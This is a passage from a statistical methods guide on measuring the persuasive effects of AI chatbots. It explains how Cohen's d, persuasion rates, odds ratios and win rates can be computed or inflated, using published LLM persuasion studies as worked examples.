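$$d = t\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_t}+\frac{1}{n_c}}$$

With 500 people in each group, the running example has a standard error of 1.77 points and a *t*-value of 5.65, and the formula correctly gives 0.36. If the researchers adjusted for the before-answers, as most careful teams do, the estimate would still be 10 points, but the standard error would fall to 0.93 because the regression removes most of the spread. The *t*-value would then be 10.7, and the same formula would give 0.68. The adjusted standard error is based on the residual standard deviation, so the analyst would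 unknowingly be dividing by that instead of the full standard deviation.

Multiplying by $\sqrt{1-R^2}$, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in outcomes that the adjustment variables explain, corrects the estimate. In the example, $R^2$ is 0.85 squared, or 0.72, and 0.68 becomes 0.36 again. A reviewer for the What Works Clearinghouse who finds only an adjusted coefficient and its *t*-value has to write to the study's authors, because these two numbers aren't enough. If the paper gives the raw standard deviation anywhere, even in a supplement, it is simplest to ignore *t* and divide the coefficient by that standard deviation.

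A larger error can occur in experiments where each person goes through both conditions. Dunlap, Cortina and colleagues (1996), in *Meta-Analysis of Experiments With Matched Groups or Repeated Measures Designs*, warned that an effect size calculated from the test statistic is too high if the analyst ignores the correlation between each person's two answers. Suppose 500 people each answer under both conditions, again with a difference of 10 points and a correlation of 0.85. The *t*-value is 14.6. Entering it in the formula for two separate groups of 500 gives 0.92, more than two and a half times the ordinary *d*. The correct formula for $n$ people, $d = t\sqrt{2(1-\rho)/n}$, gives 0.36.

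Averaging answers before analysis can also inflate the effect size. If researchers average the answers for each issue or message and then analyse those averages, the standard deviation they report describes the averages, which vary much less than people do. In a worked example from the What Works Clearinghouse, with 220 pupils in 22 groups, reading scores differ by 2.56 points between the two conditions. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group averages gives an effect of about 0.7. Correcting to the level of individual pupils, on the assumption that a fifth of the variation lies between groups, gives 0.36.

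Readers can often catch these errors by dividing the reported shift in scale points by the reported *d*, which gives the standard deviation used to calculate *d*. On a contested political question with a 0–100 scale, a standard deviation near 28 is plausible. One near 15 means either that the participants held unusually similar opinions or that someone used the standard deviation of changes or residuals.

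### Noisy questions shrink *d*

Even with the right denominator, *d* depends on how well the questionnaire measures opinion. A person's answer combines the opinion with noise from misreadings, odd interpretations of a word or a careless click. Random noise cancels out of a group's mean, so it doesn't bias the shift in scale points. It does widen the spread of answers and so reduces *d*. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people, and

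$$d_{\text{observed}} = d_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Suppose a single agreement item has a reliability of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 28. The standard deviation of the underlying opinions is then $28\sqrt{0.6}$, or 21.7, and a true shift of 10 points is worth 0.46 without noise and 0.36 with it. (A before–after correlation of 0.85 is compatible with this. Someone who reads an ambiguous word in an unusual way will probably read it the same way ten minutes later, so part of the noise repeats itself.)

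Averaging several items removes part of the noise. If $k$ items each have reliability $R$ and their errors are unrelated, their average has a reliability of

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

Three items that each have a reliability of 0.6 have a combined reliability of 0.82, and ten have 0.94. The same true shift of 10 points gives a *d* of 0.42 with three items and 0.45 with ten. A study with three items will therefore report an effect 17 percent larger than a study with one item, even if the message and the attitude change are the same. This assumes that the message moves all the items equally. If it moves only one of the three, the average shift is a third as large, which easily outweighs the gain in reliability.

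Dividing the observed *d* by the square root of the reliability undoes the shrinkage caused by measurement error. Baguley reports that few researchers outside specialist fields make this correction, and that those who do often correct too little, because their estimates of reliability miss some sources of error. For a single item that participants answer once, the reliability estimate has to come from another study.

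### Selected samples enlarge *d*

Recruitment also changes the denominator. Many persuasion studies admit only people who already hold a certain view, to test whether they will give it up. The experiment on conspiracy beliefs, which recruited believers, is a well-known example. People who share a view differ less from one another than the population does, so the standard deviation is smaller and the same change in attitude produces a larger *d*.

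Suppose that before-answers in the population follow a normal curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 28, and that researchers admit only people who answer above 50. The before-answers in this sample have a standard deviation of about 16. If the before–after correlation in the whole population is 0.85, the sample's after-answers have a standard deviation of about 20, because opinions that started close together drift apart a little. If a message moves everyone by 10 points, dividing by the standard deviation of the after-answers gives a *d* of 0.50, compared with 0.36 in the unselected population. Dividing by the standard deviation of the before-answers, as Morris prefers, gives 0.63, so selecting people by their first answer distorts this version of *d* more. A study that recruits firm supporters and firm opponents but leaves out the middle gets a smaller *d* than the unselected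 population would give. If its standard deviation is 40, the same shift gives 0.25.

When groups differ in spread, standardizing can reverse the comparison between them. Baguley gives an example from attention research, in which Buchner and Mayr (2004) measured how much more slowly people responded to a sound they had just ignored. Older adults slowed by 86 milliseconds and younger adults by 53. Because the older adults' times varied much more, their standardized effect was smaller, 0.58 against 0.83. Buchner and Mayr argue that an apparent difference between young and old in the literature arose this way. The same could happen in a persuasion study that compares, say, committed party members with undecided voters and reports only *d* for each.

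An analyst who knows the standard deviation of opinion in the wider population, for instance from a representative survey with the same item, can correct for this by dividing every study's shift by that number. The result is 0.36 for both the selected sample and the unselected one. Such surveys rarely exist for the items that persuasion researchers write.

### Small, medium and large

Cohen proposed that researchers treat a *d* of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. In his 1988 textbook on statistical power, he illustrated these values with differences in height. The average heights of 15- and 16-year-old girls differ by a *d* of about 0.2, and those of 13- and 18-year-old girls by about 0.8.

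Cohen attached warnings to his benchmarks that later users have mostly omitted. He wrote that "small," "medium" and "large" are relative to the field, the topic and the research method, and he offered the values for use only when nothing better was available. He meant them mainly to help researchers decide how many participants to recruit before they had any data. The three values didn't come from a survey of actual findings, let alone findings on persuasion.

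Cohen's benchmarks for *d* (0.2 small, 0.5 medium, 0.8 large) don't match his benchmarks for the correlation coefficient *r*, which are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. With groups of equal size, *r* converts to *d* by the formula $2r/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which turns the *r* benchmarks into *d* values of 0.20, 0.63 and 1.15. Ferguson (2009), in *An Effect Size Primer*, points out that Cohen never aligned the two sets. A result can therefore drop from "large" to "medium" when reported as *r* instead of *d*. The choice of denominator for *d* can also change the label, since 0.36 is closer to "medium" than to "small" and 0.68 is between "medium" and "large".

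Persuasion research itself would provide a better benchmark. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 30 meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. Each meta-analysis examined one choice in writing a message, such as whether to tell a story or address opposing arguments. The average effects ranged from practically zero to an *r* of 0.287, with a median of about 0.10, or a *d* of 0.20. Mentioning opposing arguments made no difference on average (*r* = −0.002), narratives were more persuasive than other formats (*r* = 0.067), and more evidence was more persuasive than less (*r* = 0.225). For 28 of the 30 choices, the plausible range for a new study included effects in the opposite direction to the average.

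An AI study's *d* of 0.36 and O'Keefe and Hoeken's median of 0.20 come from different contrasts, so they don't show that the AI is almost twice as persuasive as a typical human message. O'Keefe and Hoeken included only studies that compared one version of a message with another, and they excluded meta-analyses whose control groups received no message. They also warn that some readers have wrongly taken small effects of this kind to mean that persuasive messages don't work. If one version of a leaflet raises support from 45 to 55 and another raises it from 45 to 53, both work well, with a *d* of 0.36 and 0.29 against no message, but the *d* between the two versions is only 0.07.

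The Levers study contains both kinds of contrast. If the standard deviation were 28, as in the running example, the model instructed to supply facts would have an effect of 0.38 against the control group and 0.08 against the model given a basic instruction to persuade. Only the 0.08 is comparable to O'Keefe and Hoeken's median, and it is unremarkable by that standard. Studies that compare an AI with a human persuader arguing for the same position also contrast two messages, so the older literature would lead one to expect a small *d* even if both persuaders are effective.

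### The dispute over standardizing

Some methodologists would rather not use *d* because of these problems. Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui argued against standardized measures in epidemiology in a 1986 paper whose title calls it a "fallacy" to use standardized coefficients as measures of effect. They object that standardizing mixes the effect with the spread of the variables in a particular sample. Studies with the same effect can then appear to disagree, as in the selected sample above, and studies with different effects can appear to agree. A shift of 10 points in a population with a standard deviation of 28 and a shift of 5 points in one with a standard deviation of 14 both give a *d* of 0.36, although the first message moved people twice as far.

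Baguley prefers raw units in psychology partly because of the same objection, and adds that if a scale means little, dividing by the standard deviation only hides the problem without fixing it.

Meta-analysts reply that they often have to standardize. One study may measure agreement on a 0–100 scale, another the amount of money people donate, and a third how many minutes they spend on a task. These results can't be averaged together without a common unit, and rescaling them to a common range doesn't provide one. One meta-analysis comparing LLMs with human persuaders therefore uses Hedges' *g*. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, notes that psychologists often invent measures for a single study. Raw differences may be enough for weight or a standard IQ test, but readers can't judge the size of a difference on a questionnaire they have never seen.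 The article cites Grissom and Kim (2012), who recommend reporting both raw and standardized effect sizes even when the units are familiar.

The American Psychological Association takes a position between the two. The University of Melbourne's *What is an effect size?* quotes it as usually preferring raw differences if the units have practical meaning, and its example is cigarettes per day. Points on an agreement scale are a borderline case by that test.

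Defenders of standardizing can also argue that analysts can remedy its distortions by using raw standard deviations, correcting for reliability and allowing for selective recruitment. Baguley answers that these corrections at best make *d* as good as the raw difference, which never had these problems, and that each one can introduce new errors. His answer is convincing for studies that share a scale but less so for studies that don't, and he himself makes an exception for similar effects measured in different units. Even then, he would first try converting scores to a percentage of the maximum possible score, which assumes that the ends of the scales are comparable rather than the standard deviations.

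For AI persuasion, much of the disagreement is avoidable. A large part of the literature measures attitudes on agreement scales, so effects can be reported in scale points, and *d* adds little beyond more chances for error. Researchers need *d* or *g* when they combine attitudes with donations or other behaviour. If a paper reports each group's size, mean and raw standard deviation, along with the before–after correlation, readers can calculate whichever effect size a comparison requires.

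## Share of people who cross the midpoint or are persuaded

A campaign manager who hears that a chatbot moved opinion by 10 scale points, or by a *d* of 0.36, will probably ask how many people changed sides. Researchers answer with at least four different counts, and writers often call all of them the share of people "persuaded".

### Four counts from one experiment

Suppose participants in the running example also answered before the treatment, with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 28 in both groups. Without a message, people's first and second answers correlate at 0.85. The message raises everyone's second answer by 10 points. People who answer above 50 are supporters, and those below 50 are opponents.

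| Count | Control | Treated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share above the midpoint at the end | 43% | 57% | 14 percentage points |
| Share of initial opponents who end as supporters | 15% | 31% | 16 percentage points |
| Share whose answer rose by more than 10 points | 26% | 50% | 24 percentage points |
| Persuasion rate | | | 25% |

The first count needs only the final answers. The second also needs the first answers, and it is a share of the initial opponents, not of all participants. The third is meant to count everyone who moved at all. On a 0–100 scale almost everyone picks a slightly different number the second time, so researchers have to set a minimum change, and the result depends on where they set it. In this example the message moved everyone, but only half of them pass a 10-point minimum. The persuasion rate divides the 14 percentage points by the 57 percent of the control group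 who don't support the statement.

The same data would give some basis for a press release headline saying the chatbot persuaded 14, 25, 31, 50 or even 100 percent of people.

### Crossings without a message

In the control group, which nobody tried to persuade, 15 percent of initial opponents ended as supporters. They made up 8.7 percent of the whole group, and another 8.7 percent switched from support to opposition, so the share of supporters stayed at 43 percent. People misread a statement, click carelessly or feel a little different ten minutes later, and even a small change can move someone who starts near 50 across the midpoint.

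Researchers who follow only the opponents see only one of these two flows. Their results are also affected by regression to the mean. People whose first answer was unusually low tend to give a less extreme second answer, because the first was partly due to chance. In the example, the control group's initial opponents rise from a mean of about 26 to about 29 without any message. More people cross the midpoint when the question is noisier. If the two answers correlated at 0.70 instead of 0.85, 22 percent of the control group's opponents would end as supporters.

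In the treated group, 17.6 percent of participants cross upwards, which is the gross conversion, and 3.5 percent cross downwards. Net conversion is the difference, about 14 percent. A study without a control group would probably report that 31 percent of opponents changed sides, although nearly half of them would have crossed anyway. Subtracting the control group's crossings corrects for this, just as subtracting the control mean removes drift from a shift in scale points.

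### Starting near the midpoint, or exactly on it

If a message moves everyone up by 10 points, the people it carries across the midpoint are those who would otherwise have answered between 40 and 50. In the running example they are 14 percent of participants. If everyone would otherwise have answered 45, the same message would turn the whole sample into supporters. If half would have answered 10 and the other half 90, it would not convert anyone. All three experiments would report a shift of 10 scale points. (When opinions follow a normal curve, researchers can calculate the crossing share from the means and the standard deviation, which a later section explains.)

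A high share of people crossing the midpoint may therefore mean only that the researchers picked issues on which many people were wavering. The same chatbot would move fewer people across the midpoint on issues where most participants already had firm views, even if it shifted their answers by the same amount.

Undecided people often choose the midpoint of a scale, and researchers have to decide how to count them. Suppose that on a five-point item 40 percent of the control group disagree, 20 percent are neutral and 40 percent agree, while the treated group divides into 30, 25 and 45 percent. If neutral answers count as not supporting the statement, the message raised support by 5 percentage points. If they count as not opposing it, the effect is 10 points. Dropping the neutral answers also gives 10, because support among the rest rises from 50 to 60 percent, but this breaks the randomization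 because the message influences who is neutral, so the people who remain in the two groups are no longer alike. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) groups indifference with opposition, so its count includes people who move from "neutral" to "agree" after a chatbot's arguments but not those who move from "disagree" to "neutral".

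### The persuasion rate

Economists who study advertising and campaigns wanted a number that they could compare across audiences with different starting points. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey that a journal published the following year, used the persuasion rate for this purpose and credited it to a 2007 study of Fox News. If everyone in the treated group receives the message and nobody in the control group does, it is

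$$f = \frac{y_T - y_C}{1 - y_C}$$

where $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of the treated and control groups who take the action or hold the view. The denominator is the share who were still open to conversion. In an early experiment, published in 1926, Harold Gosnell sent some residents a card reminding them to register to vote. Registration was 42 percent among them and 33 percent in the control group, so the rate is 9/67, or 13.4 percent.

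Outside the laboratory, many people in the treated group never see the message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow start from the assumption that exposure is random and that the message convinces the same fraction $f$ of unconvinced people wherever it arrives. If $y_0$ is the share who would act with no message and $e_i$ the share of group $i$ who receive it, then

$$y_i = y_0 + e_i f (1 - y_0)$$

Subtracting the control group's equation from the treated group's and solving for $f$ gives the general formula:

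$$f = \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's example, a mailing that raises turnout by only 1 percentage point has a persuasion rate of 50 percent if 10 percent of the treated group received it and 80 percent would have voted anyway. The calculation is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2).

Researchers can rarely observe $y_0$ and usually substitute the control share $y_C$. This works if few people in the control group saw the message or if the effect is small. Otherwise it biases the rate upwards. Suppose the message reached 80 percent of the treated group and 30 percent of the control group, and the shares who acted were 50 and 40 percent. The equations give 34 percent for $y_0$ and a rate of 30 percent, while using $y_C$ gives a rate of 33 percent.

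The persuasion rate can rank two results differently from the percentage increase in purchases. When one company sent its customers more catalogues, purchases rose by 5 percent among frequent buyers and 14 percent among infrequent ones, yet DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculate a higher persuasion rate for the frequent buyers, 7.0 against 4.3 percent. The rate counts customers who buy at least once, and fewer frequent buyers were left to persuade because more of them would have bought anyway.

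Researchers often have to guess how many people a message reached, and halving that number doubles the estimated persuasion rate. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric, estimates that messages of blame have a persuasion rate of 0.94 percent for donations, assuming they reached everyone they could have. If they reached a tenth of those people, the rate would be about 9.45 percent.

Even with accurate exposure figures, the two parts of the formula may describe different people. If canvassers mostly find pensioners at home, dividing by exposure gives the effect on the people they found, while $1 - y_0$ refers to the whole electorate. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) raises this objection to a calculation for Italian voters. Dividing a 5.6-point difference in voting by a 60-point difference in exposure, and then by the 54 percent left to convince,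 gives a rate of 17 percent, but that figure isn't the persuasion rate of any meaningful group.

Most chatbot experiments require participants to hold the conversation, so exposure is nearly complete and the simple formula is enough, but the resulting rate describes people who were paid to take part.

### How many people an average can conceal

A mean shift of 10 scale points can come from everyone moving by 10 or from one person in ten moving by 100. Researchers can't count the people who moved because they can't observe the effect on each person, but they can calculate the lowest and highest numbers that fit the data.

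In the running example, 43 percent of people are supporters without the message and 57 percent with it. The message may have won over 14 percent of people and put nobody off. At the other extreme, it could have won over all 57 percent who weren't supporters and driven away all 43 percent who were. The second case is psychologically absurd, but it produces the same two shares. Based on those shares alone, the message could have won over anywhere from 14 to 57 percent of people, and the persuasion rate could be anywhere from 25 to 100 percent.

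Asking people for their views before they receive the message narrows the possible range for the share persuaded. Most initial supporters in the control group remain supporters without the message, so the message can't have won over many initial supporters in the treatment group. When researchers calculate the limits separately for initial supporters and initial opponents and add them up, the highest possible share falls from 57 to 26 percent, while the lowest stays at 14 percent.

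To get a single number, researchers have to assume that the message drives nobody away. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) defines the persuasion rate as a causal quantity, the probability that a person who would not act without the message acts with it. Under full exposure, the usual formula equals this probability if there is no backlash; otherwise, it gives only the lowest value the data allow. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, use similar assumptions, that effects run in one direction, to study televised election debates. They don't require random assignment, so they get a range instead of a single estimate. The range is still useful because even its top is modest, which limits how large the effect of the debates could be.

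The same reasoning applies to the number of people who moved at all. In the running example, one person in ten moving by 100 is impossible, since a tenth of the control group would have to answer 0. The two groups' answers overlap by 86 percent, so 86 percent of people might have given the same answer either way while the other 14 percent moved by an average of about 70 points. If the study also collected answers beforehand, and these correlate at 0.85 with the later answers, the minimum rises to about 27 percent, who would have moved by an average of 38 points. The maximum is 100 percent in both cases. So even a careful experiment with a clear average effect can't show whether everyone moved a little or about a quarter of the participants moved a lot.

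Coppock (2019) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that everyone responds to persuasive information by updating in the same direction and by about the same amount. Experiments can test this for groups such as Democrats and Republicans. If many such groups shift similarly, it is less plausible that a message converts a few people and leaves the rest unchanged. Experiments can't rule this out, though, because each group could contain the same proportion of converts.

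### The conspiracy-belief experiment

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known AI study to report both the average change in belief and the share of people who stopped believing. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it, while a control group chatted with the AI about an unrelated subject. The conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average, according to *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, the researchers' popular account in Slovenian. Belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect was still present two months later. About a quarter of participants said afterwards that they no longer believed the theory.

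The 20 percent is a relative fall in the average belief, though readers can easily mistake it for a share of people. From a starting average of 80, it would be 16 scale points, and from 60 it would be 12. It also doesn't determine how many people crossed the midpoint of 50. If everyone's belief had fallen by exactly a fifth, only people who started below 62.5 would have ended below 50.

The quarter is a gross figure from people who had the debunking conversation. Everyone in the sample began as a believer, so any random crossings of the midpoint were downwards, and the control group's crossings must be subtracted before the rest are attributed to the chatbot. This correction is small if most participants started far above 50. Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* noted that most people still believed the theory after the conversation.

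*Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied screening criteria inconsistently and that an error in merging code had added spliced rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that a corrected analysis gave results of similar size, which the journal was then evaluating. Their correction files of September 2026 still show a fall of about 20 percent among 2,044 believers with complete answers. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

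Later experiments from this line of research also found that such conversations lower belief:

- *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested 955 people to see whether it matters who seems to be speaking. As Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reported, the change didn't depend on whether participants took the AI for a machine or a person.
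- *Just the facts* varied the conversation in eight ways with 1,297 participants, and the effect survived most of the changes.
- *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* found a substantial reduction among 1,224 American adults who endorsed such a theory. Participants who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews also became more favourable.

Another study tested a chatbot on conspiracy theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when the events were only days or weeks old. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the conversations lowered belief among 1,514 adults by around 7 scale points compared with the control group. Cornell University described the chatbot as five to seven times as effective as a fact sheet. That would put the fact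 sheet's effect at a little over 1 point, so a small change in that estimate would change the ratio a lot.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that average shifts can hide different patterns of individual change. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. Both versions moved average belief substantially, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. But arguing against the theory produced more large individual changes. Comparing the two means would have missed this difference, as would assuming that everyone moves by about the same amount.

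### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues converted attitude changes into a cost per persuaded voter to find out whether a campaign could win over more voters per dollar with chatbots than with its usual methods. They estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with chatbots and $100 with traditional campaigning.

The first experiment had 5,198 participants. Some talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Others watched either a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case or an unrelated video. Participants rated three immigration policies on five-point scales. Compared with the unrelated video, the chatbot raised the average rating by 0.363 points and the teacher's video raised it by 0.349. On a 0–100 scale, these effects equal 9.1 and 8.7 points. Five weeks later, they were 5.2 and 4.9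 points on the same 0–100 scale.

To get from there to persuaded voters, the researchers recoded each answer as 1 for any support and 0 for opposition or indifference. They then compared the shares of supporters, and both the chatbot and the video raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points. This is the effect on people who receive the message. A campaign also has to get the message to them, and Chen and colleagues used real-world figures for the cost of exposure in a simulation. In its simplest form, the calculation is

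$$\text{cost per persuaded voter} = \frac{\text{cost per person reached}}{\text{net share persuaded among those reached}}$$

If a completed conversation cost $8 (an invented figure), an effect of 13 percentage points would mean a cost of about $62 per persuaded voter. This "persuaded voter" is a statistical unit. Nobody can identify which 13 people in a hundred were persuaded, some of them may have moved only from "neutral" to "somewhat agree", and the figure doesn't measure how anyone voted.

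The cost also depends on when the researchers count converts. If the share of converts fell over five weeks by the same proportion as the average shift, the cost would rise from $62 to about $108. That $46 increase is similar to the published gap of $26 to $52 between chatbots and traditional campaigning, so a fair comparison must count the voters persuaded by each method after the same delay. Chen and colleagues don't conclude that chatbots are the greater threat. They point out that campaigns can currently expand traditional methods much more easily, because few voters are willing to argue about politics with a chatbot.

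### The dispute over cutting a scale in two

Statisticians have long objected to dichotomizing, or turning a scale into a yes-or-no outcome, because it discards information. A cut at 50 counts a move from 49 to 51 as a full conversion but ignores a move from 5 to 45. With 500 people in each group, the running example's effect is 5.7 standard errors from zero on the scale but 4.5 after the cut. The researchers would need about 55 percent more participants to regain the lost precision.

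The cutoff is also arbitrary. If the researchers counted only answers above 80 as support, the same data would give a difference of 8 percentage points instead of 14, and a persuasion rate of 9 percent instead of 25. Researchers who set the cutoff after seeing the results can therefore pick one that makes the effect look larger or smaller.

The two measures gave different results for the same participants in the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, which compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. By share of supporters, the advertisements were ahead by 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 1 point, which is no detectable difference. On the full scale they were ahead by about 1.5 scale points, a gap that chance would produce less than 2 percent of the time. The results don't necessarily conflict, because at the running example's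 ratio, 1.5 scale points correspond to about 2 percentage points, which is roughly the largest difference that the result for share of supporters can't rule out. Rankings can also change with the measure. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), Grok 4 was behind GPT-4.1 on the minimum wage on the full scale but narrowly ahead by share of supporters.

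Defenders of the yes-or-no outcome reply that voting, buying and signing a petition are yes-or-no decisions. A campaign gains nothing from a voter who dislikes its candidate less but still votes for the opponent. This argument is convincing when researchers observe the decision itself, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow built their survey around such cases, leaving out literatures that rely mainly on self-reported attitudes. The argument is weaker when researchers split an agreement scale at 50, because nobody has shown that people act on an opinion once it passes the midpoint. Some people will sign a petition at 55, while others won't at 90. Researchers who want to count votes would do better to ask people how they will vote and report the shift on the agreement scale separately.

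## Win rates and odds ratios

For a yes-or-no outcome, researchers often report an odds ratio instead of the difference between two proportions. An extension of the same method handles answers on an ordered scale. Researchers can also convert an odds ratio into a win rate, the percentage of paired comparisons in which one persuader's result beats another's. The widely quoted figure that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters 64 percent of the time probably came from such a conversion.

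### Odds and odds ratios

The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 50 percent means odds of 1, and a probability of 80 percent means odds of 4. The odds ratio divides the treated group's odds by the control group's:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_t/(1-p_t)}{p_c/(1-p_c)}$$

In the running example, 57 percent of the treated group and 43 percent of the control group answer above the midpoint. Their odds are 1.33 and 0.75, so the odds ratio is 1.77, and a researcher could write that the chatbot raised the odds of support by 77 percent. The researcher could also write, from the same data, that it raised support by 14 percentage points, or by a third.

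Many readers take "77 percent higher odds" to mean "77 percent more likely". The two are close only when the outcome is rare. The next table applies the GPT-4 study's odds ratio of 1.812 to different starting shares.

| Share who agree in the comparison group | Share who agree in the treated group | Difference in percentage points | Relative increase in the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.6% | 1.6 | 78% |
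| 10% | 16.8% | 6.8 | 68% |
| 30% | 43.7% | 13.7 | 46% |
| 50% | 64.4% | 14.4 | 29% |
| 90% | 94.2% | 4.2 | 5% |

An odds ratio also changes when researchers adjust for starting answers, even if randomization worked perfectly. Suppose again that first and second answers in the running example correlate at 0.85. Among people who first answered 45, about 37 percent end above the midpoint without the message and 63 percent with it, which gives an odds ratio of 3.0. The odds ratio is 3.3 among people who started at 30 or at 60, but 1.77 across all participants. The adjusted and unadjusted odds ratios are both correct. As with a *d* calculated from residuals, the adjusted figure is larger because the same 10-point shift is larger relative to the smaller spread among people with the same starting answer.

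The comparison condition matters as much for odds ratios as for other metrics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) splits participants by their first answer. Those who initially opposed the AI's goal could "flip", and those who were neutral or already on its side could strengthen their belief. The paper reports both outcomes as odds ratios relative to a condition in which participants used flip cards instead of AI. The cards were also meant to move people in a particular direction, so an odds ratio of 1 would mean that the AI did as well as the cards, not that it left everyone's beliefs unchanged.

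### One odds ratio for an ordered scale

A five-point agreement scale has four places where researchers could cut it in two: above 1, above 2, above 3 and above 4. Each cut has its own odds ratio. The proportional-odds model uses all four cuts and assumes that the treatment multiplies the odds by the same number at each:

$$\log \frac{P(Y > a)}{P(Y \le a)} = \alpha_a + \beta T, \qquad a = 1, 2, 3, 4$$

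Here $Y$ is the answer and $T$ is 1 for treated people and 0 for the others. The four values $\alpha_a$ describe how the comparison group's answers are spread over the scale, and $e^{\beta}$ is the common odds ratio.

Suppose a fifth of the comparison group picks each of five options, so that 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent answer above the four cuts between them. With an odds ratio of 1.812, 88, 73, 55 and 31 percent of the treated group answer above the same cuts. The differences range from 8 to 15 percentage points, but the odds ratio is the same at every cut.

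The model uses only the order of the answers, so researchers don't have to treat all steps as equal, as they do when they average the numbers 1 to 5. But they do have to assume that the odds ratio is the same at every cut. If a message turns strong opponents into mild ones but wins no new supporters, the odds ratio is high at the lowest cut and 1 at the upper ones, so no single figure describes both. Researchers can test for such differences, though a small experiment will often miss them.

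### The GPT-4 debate study

Francesco Salvi and colleagues used a version of this model in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The 900 participants took part in short online debates. The 12 conditions varied by whether the opponent was a human or GPT-4, whether the opponent had personal information about the participant, and whether people held weak, medium or strong opinions on the topic.

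*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier working paper with 820 participants, describes the procedure in detail. Participants rated a proposition, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation, from 1 to 5. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a side to argue. Participants had four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion, and then rated the proposition again. In the personalized conditions, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers scored all answers so that a higher number meant closer agreement with the opponent's side.

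Their model keeps each treatment's odds ratio the same across the four cuts but lets the effect of the starting answer vary. They chose it after a test showed that the starting answers clearly violated the equal-odds assumption. The same test showed no clear violation for personalized GPT-4 (P = 0.32). That is reassuring but not conclusive, because the condition had only about 150 debates.

In the published study, people who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal information had 81.2 percent higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human without such access (95% interval: 26.0 to 160.7 percent). The working paper also reports that GPT-4 without personal information raised the odds by 21.3 percent (−16.7 to 76.6), while humans who had the information lowered them by 17.4 percent (−46.1 to 26.5). Neither result is statistically distinguishable from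 zero.

The experiment doesn't establish that personalization was the reason personalized GPT-4 out-argued these human opponents. Many readers concluded that it was, and the article originally supported them by reporting that personalized GPT-4 also beat plain GPT-4 (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. The corrected advantage over plain GPT-4 is 48.7 percent, with an interval from −2.9 to 127.6 percent and P = 0.07. The evidence that personalized GPT-4 out-argued the human opponents still stands.

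### From 81.2 percent to 64.4 percent

The article's abstract also reports that, in debate pairs where the AI and the human "were not equally persuasive", personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time. The abstract doesn't explain the calculation, but the number follows from the odds ratio:

$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} = 0.644$$

This formula gives a true win rate if the outcome has two categories. Pick one person who debated GPT-4 and one who debated a human, and suppose each ends up either agreeing or disagreeing with the opponent. GPT-4 wins the comparison if its listener agrees and the human's listener doesn't, which has the probability $p_A(1-p_H)$. It loses with probability $p_H(1-p_A)$. All other pairs are ties. Wins divided by losses is

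$$\frac{p_A(1-p_H)}{p_H(1-p_A)} = \text{OR}$$

and so wins make up OR/(1 + OR) of the pairs that aren't tied.

With more than two categories, the formula overstates the win rate. On a very fine scale, where ties hardly occur and the answers follow a logistic curve (similar to the normal curve but with heavier tails), the win rate is

$$\frac{\text{OR}\,(\text{OR} - 1 - \ln \text{OR})}{(\text{OR} - 1)^2}$$

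This gives 59.8 percent for an odds ratio of 1.812. The five-point example above, with a fifth of the comparison group at each option, gives 61.7 percent after dropping ties. The debate study used a five-point scale, so counting actual pairs would probably have given somewhat less than 64.4 percent.

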